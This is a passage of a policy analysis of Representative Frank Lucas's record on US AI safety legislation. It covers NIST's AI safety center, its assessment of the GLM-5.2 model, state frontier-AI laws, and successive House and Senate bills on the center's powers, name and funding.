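Three years after the letter, much of the guidance, including the November document on uplift, was still in draft. But the center had been testing models all along with the methods it had. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026, and the center finished assessing it on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable model yet whose weights anyone can download. NIST says the center has also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. So the government already uses imperfect tests to make decisions.

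The GLM-5.2 results also suggest that waiting is risky. NIST found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. NIST has since reported that another downloadable model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 on a test of how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Once people have downloaded such a model, a new rule cannot recall their copies. A legislature that waits a few years for better measurements may act several model generations too late.

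AI has also changed enormously since the letter. Hammond writes in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that leading chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023, but that by November 2026 the best models were making mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars. That progress makes the letter's skepticism about claims of advanced AI risk look dated. In its mission statement, the renamed center now calls the dangers it tests for "demonstrable risks", according to NIST. The members' point about method holds up better, because a correct warning can still rest on a poor study, and an agency deciding what to fund has to judge the study.

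### Rules the states wrote meanwhile

While Congress waited, three large states passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

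These laws expose a gap in Lucas's reasoning. A legislature that wanted to ban any model scoring above a certain mark on a bioweapons test would need a valid test, since a bad one could block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Lucas's caution makes sense for a law like that. But a state can order a company to publish its safety plan or report a security breach without solving any of the measurement problems that Keller and colleagues describe. The reports could also supply some of the evidence that Congress lacked in 2023. Audits depend more on agreed standards, since an auditor needs something to check against.

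Companies now face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. Lucas had complained about this kind of confusion when two federal documents conflicted. A single federal rule could have prevented the differing deadlines, but it would have required acting sooner than he wanted.

A House Republican budget bill included a provision to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Lucas voted for it, and only two Republicans voted against it.

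This vote is weak evidence that Lucas opposed regulation or had abandoned the methodical and open process he asked for in 2023. The ten-year ban was one provision in a budget bill that also covered taxes, Medicaid, border enforcement and food aid, and it came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Lucas does not sit. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who also voted yes, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was in the bill. Lucas has made no known statement about it. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, and in July Lucas voted for the bill again without it.

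## The terms on which Lucas backed putting the institute into law

Lucas cosponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), a bill to give the AI Safety Institute's work a legal basis. Jay Obernolte introduced it on September 9, 2024, with Lucas, Zoe Lofgren and Ted Lieu as the first cosponsors. Two days later, Lucas moved it through the Science Committee as chairman. The committee approved it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

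Lucas said little about the bill's contents. In his opening statement, according to the transcript Hendrix published, he spent three sentences on it and said he hoped its standards would help global AI development reflect "our values". The main source for his terms is the text he put his name to. The only term he defended at any length in his own words concerned money.

### What the center could and could not do

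The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have required NIST to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability if Congress funded it. The center's main purpose would have been to improve ways of measuring the reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety of AI systems. It would also have worked with companies, standards bodies and civil society on voluntary standards, with help from a consortium of outside groups.

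Much of this was optional. Under the bill, the center's activities "may include" testing what AI systems can do. The bill required NIST to support research on AI risks, assess how AI could threaten the economy or national security, and report to Congress each year on the center's budget and goals. A later administration could therefore have kept the center and stopped testing models without breaking the law.

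The bill also set firm limits on the center's power:

- NIST would get no new enforcement authority, and no agency would get new regulatory authority.
- No company would have to share data.
- No federal, state, local or tribal agency could use information a company gave NIST under the bill to regulate that company.
- The whole section would lapse after six years.

The limit on using information matters most in practice. If a developer had told the center that its new model helped amateurs break into hospital networks, a state regulator could not have used that disclosure against the developer, although any existing duty to report the problem would still have applied. The rule makes sense for a body that depends on voluntary cooperation, because few companies would disclose problems that a regulator could use against them. But it would have kept some of the best evidence about a company's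 risks from the agencies able to act on it.

The center had to follow federal scientific integrity policies and give employees, outside researchers and the public a confidential way to report violations. This provision resembles a request in the December 2023 letter about research standards.

The House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers. Their support isn't surprising, since the bill required nothing of them. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules, also endorsed it, arguing in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that better tests would "remove a common objection to mandatory safety audits".

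Lucas did not propose such audits, but he said in October 2023 that Congress needed the right tools before it wrote rules. The group's reasoning follows from that statement, and the center would have built some of those tools.

### The Senate's larger bill

The Senate Commerce Committee had approved its own version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178; U.S. Senate, 2024), on July 31, 2024. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the bill. FedScoop's report on the House markup, *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*, called it S. 4769, but the Congressional Budget Office's list of the Senate committee's bills shows that number belongs to the VET Artificial Intelligence Act.

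| | House bill (H.R. 9497) | Senate bill (S. 4178), as amended in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Mission | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety, and support voluntary standards | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Testbeds | None | A seven-year program run by NIST and the Energy Department |
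| Prizes | None | Optional "grand challenge" competitions |
| International work | Optional work with allies and standards bodies | A duty to seek coalitions with like-minded governments, with a bar on China until it meets its trade commitments |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | No sum for the institute |

Under the Senate bill, companies could have volunteered their models for the testbed, a facility for rigorous, repeatable testing. NIST and the Energy Department would have prioritized testing for dangers such as autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, using classified facilities if necessary. The prizes could have gone to work on anything from new chips to detecting fentanyl at the border.

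The Senate bill would also have let NIST hire more technical experts under its special authority to recruit outside the normal process. H.R. 9497 would have extended that authority from 2027 to 2029 but kept the limit at 15 people, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). The Senate bill would have doubled the limit to 30 and extended the authority to the end of 2035.

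Neither bill gave NIST new enforcement authority, and the Senate version relied on public information and whatever companies chose to provide. Lucas's refusal to create a regulator was therefore an ordinary position in Congress in 2024, which Cantwell and other Senate Democrats shared.

A spokesperson for the committee's Republican majority described the House bill to FedScoop as more "stripped down" and said it left out testbeds, prizes and international collaboration "because they fall under NIST core activities". Lucas may have had other reasons for the shorter text.

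That explanation covers only part of the difference. NIST does test technology and work with foreign standards bodies, and the House bill still kept some international work. But the testbeds relied heavily on the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the White House science office would have led the main prize program, so neither is a core NIST activity.

Democratic staff told FedScoop that the biggest differences between the bills concerned the mission's focus on safety and misuse. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, judged the House mission more focused on safety. The House bill had moved "safety" from the institute's name to its mission, while the Senate bill kept the word only in the name.

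### The new name

Lofgren supported H.R. 9497 but said at the markup that she was "disappointed" that it renamed the institute. She said the mission would not change, but that the new name "could create new confusion domestically and internationally". The Future of Life Institute also preferred the old name, because it matched the names of similar bodies abroad.

Lucas answered, "the chair notes we always work together," and asked whether anyone else wished to speak. He gave no reason for the new name that day, and no later explanation from him has been found. In his opening statement he said that the center would study "AI robustness, resilience and safety", so the new name does not show that he objected to safety research.

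Lofgren's point about foreign counterparts is somewhat weaker now, because Britain renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in 2025. Her point about confusion at home has held up better, because the executive branch has since changed the American institute's name twice and the bills now in Congress would change it again.

### "More than enough"

Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who had signed the December letter with Lucas, thought the bill's $10 million was far too little. She offered an amendment to strike the figure and leave the amount open. Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute, she said, and Canada had pledged $50 million. She withdrew the amendment at the end of her speech to avoid disrupting the committee's agenda, but said "the point had to be made". After Lucas replied, Lofgren added that Britain was putting in ten times what the bill would authorize.

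On those figures, the British commitment was at least ten times the American one and the Canadian commitment five times. But the bill's $10 million was for one year, and Stevens did not say how many years the foreign sums covered. Canada's was in Canadian dollars and spread over five years, or about US$7 million a year, which is less than H.R. 9497 offered. The British comparison is stronger, since an American software industry group said as late as February 2026 that Britain's institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart.

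Earlier in the same meeting, while discussing a different bill, Obernolte said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train. H.R. 9497 would have given the center meant to test such systems a tenth of that amount.

Lucas thanked Stevens for withdrawing the amendment and defended the bill's $10 million per year. He said this matched what Congress had given the institute for fiscal 2024 and was "more than enough to do its work at the present time". He also said that NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work that year, so the bill would authorize double that for a center doing "only a fraction" of the work.

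The $5 million figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reply, since the institute alone had received $10 million for that year. FedScoop reported that NIST had secured another $10 million for it in July from a one-time federal technology fund. No known NIST budget document supports Lucas's figure.

He may have meant what NIST had spent so far, with the fiscal year almost over. If so, a new office's slow spending is a poor guide to what it will need once it has hired its staff. He may instead have meant AI work outside the institute, but then a $10 million center would have accounted for two-thirds of NIST's AI spending, which is not a small fraction. His other argument, that the bill matched the existing budget, does not depend on the figure and is stronger, although it shows only that the bill avoided a cut.

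Lucas also said that removing the $10 million limit "amounts to handing over a blank check", which he thought would not be responsible. This overstated the danger, because appropriators would still have set the center's funding each year. The committee would have lost its chance to recommend a ceiling, which is a real but smaller problem.

Lucas spoke of $10 million "per year", but his bill authorized that sum only for fiscal 2025, leaving most of the center's planned six years without a funding cap. He also told Stevens that he was "happy to discuss the appropriate level of funding going forward", so $10 million was not necessarily his permanent limit.

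### What happened to the two bills

Neither bill reached a vote in its full chamber. The American Institute of Physics tracker, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), lists the committee's approval as the last action on H.R. 9497. Cantwell sent the Senate bill to the full Senate on December 18, 2024. Both bills expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, in January 2025, just as Lucas gave up the chair.

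Obernolte said at a committee hearing in February 2025, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). He introduced his next stand-alone bill to establish the center in June 2026.

### The Senate tries again

Young and Cantwell were the first to try again, introducing the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on February 26, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill uses the Trump administration's name for the center, CAISI, and keeps the mission from their 2024 bill. NIST would still get no new enforcement authority.

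The center's functions grew from 7 to 17. The additions include helping federal agencies run their own evaluations, studying safeguards against AI-assisted weapons development, and examining weak points in the supply of computer chips. The center would also have to list the occupations that need AI training, which has little to do with measuring AI systems.

S. 3952 keeps Lucas's limits on power but not his preference for a small center with a narrow job, since it restores the testbeds, prizes and foreign coalitions. The senators' announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* (Senate Commerce Committee), includes endorsements from technology trade groups and from organizations that campaign for AI safety. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and no vote on it was known by early December 2026.

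### Obernolte's second bill

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is the nearest successor to the bill Lucas backed. Obernolte introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. It would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI). The committee's summary mentions no penalties or new duties for companies.

The bill would authorize a larger sum, $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte, who had sponsored the $10 million bill in 2024, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to lift the cap on expert hires. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. Brian Babin, Lucas's successor as chairman, said he supported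 a higher figure and would work with the sponsors to reach one.

The center's duties had also grown. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* record, members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their results, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own. H.R. 9497 had not included the last of these. Lucas had called $10 million enough "at the present time", so a center with these tasks could reasonably cost more without contradicting him.

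Appropriators have been slower than the authorizing committee. Roll Call reported that Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the institute received two years earlier. The office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, puts the current figure at $15 million. Both amounts are less than H.R. 9363 would authorize.

Lucas had left the committee, so he could not vote on the bill there. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) page lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors but doesn't name them, so Lucas may or may not be one of them. No statement by him about the bill has been found. As of mid-November, the last action listed was still the committee's approval.

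H.R. 8516, another House bill in the current Congress, uses the name CAISI and repeats almost word for word the clause that would have established the center in the 2024 bill, H.R. 9497, according to the text on the legislative website Bill Sponsor.

### A draft with binding audits

Obernolte and Trahan went much further in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, the center would keep writing voluntary guidelines and also help run a system of binding rules for the largest AI developers.

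Those developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). They would also have to hire private verification organizations, licensed by the center, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Developers that did not comply could face civil penalties and court orders. The commerce secretary could write rules on minimum quality standards, and state attorneys general could help enforce the law.

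The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) used the word "appropriate" for this funding, but Trahan's office calls it an authorization.

The draft describes a different kind of body from the one Lucas backed. H.R. 9497 ruled out new regulatory authority and compulsory data sharing, while the draft provides for both. Companies may be less frank with a testing center that also licenses their auditors, which is a good argument for keeping the two jobs apart. But a center that depends on goodwill learns little about a company that refuses to cooperate, and audits would address that problem.

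Other parts of the draft are closer to Lucas's approach. For three years, the draft would override some state laws on developing AI models, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Voluntary NIST standards would also replace part of a California law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video.

Lucas would not necessarily oppose the rest either. In 2023 he said he was not against all regulation of AI, and he asked for an open process. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft for comment before introducing it, which fits that request. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), names four other House members who supported the release, and Lucas is not one of them. A stand-alone bill drawn from the draft followed in July, but it isn't clear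 how many of the binding duties it kept or whether Lucas has taken a position on it.

No floor vote on any of these proposals was known by early December 2026. The introduced bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. If the House held a roll-call vote on H.R. 9363 before then, it would be Lucas's first chance to cast a recorded vote on a stand-alone bill to put the center into law.
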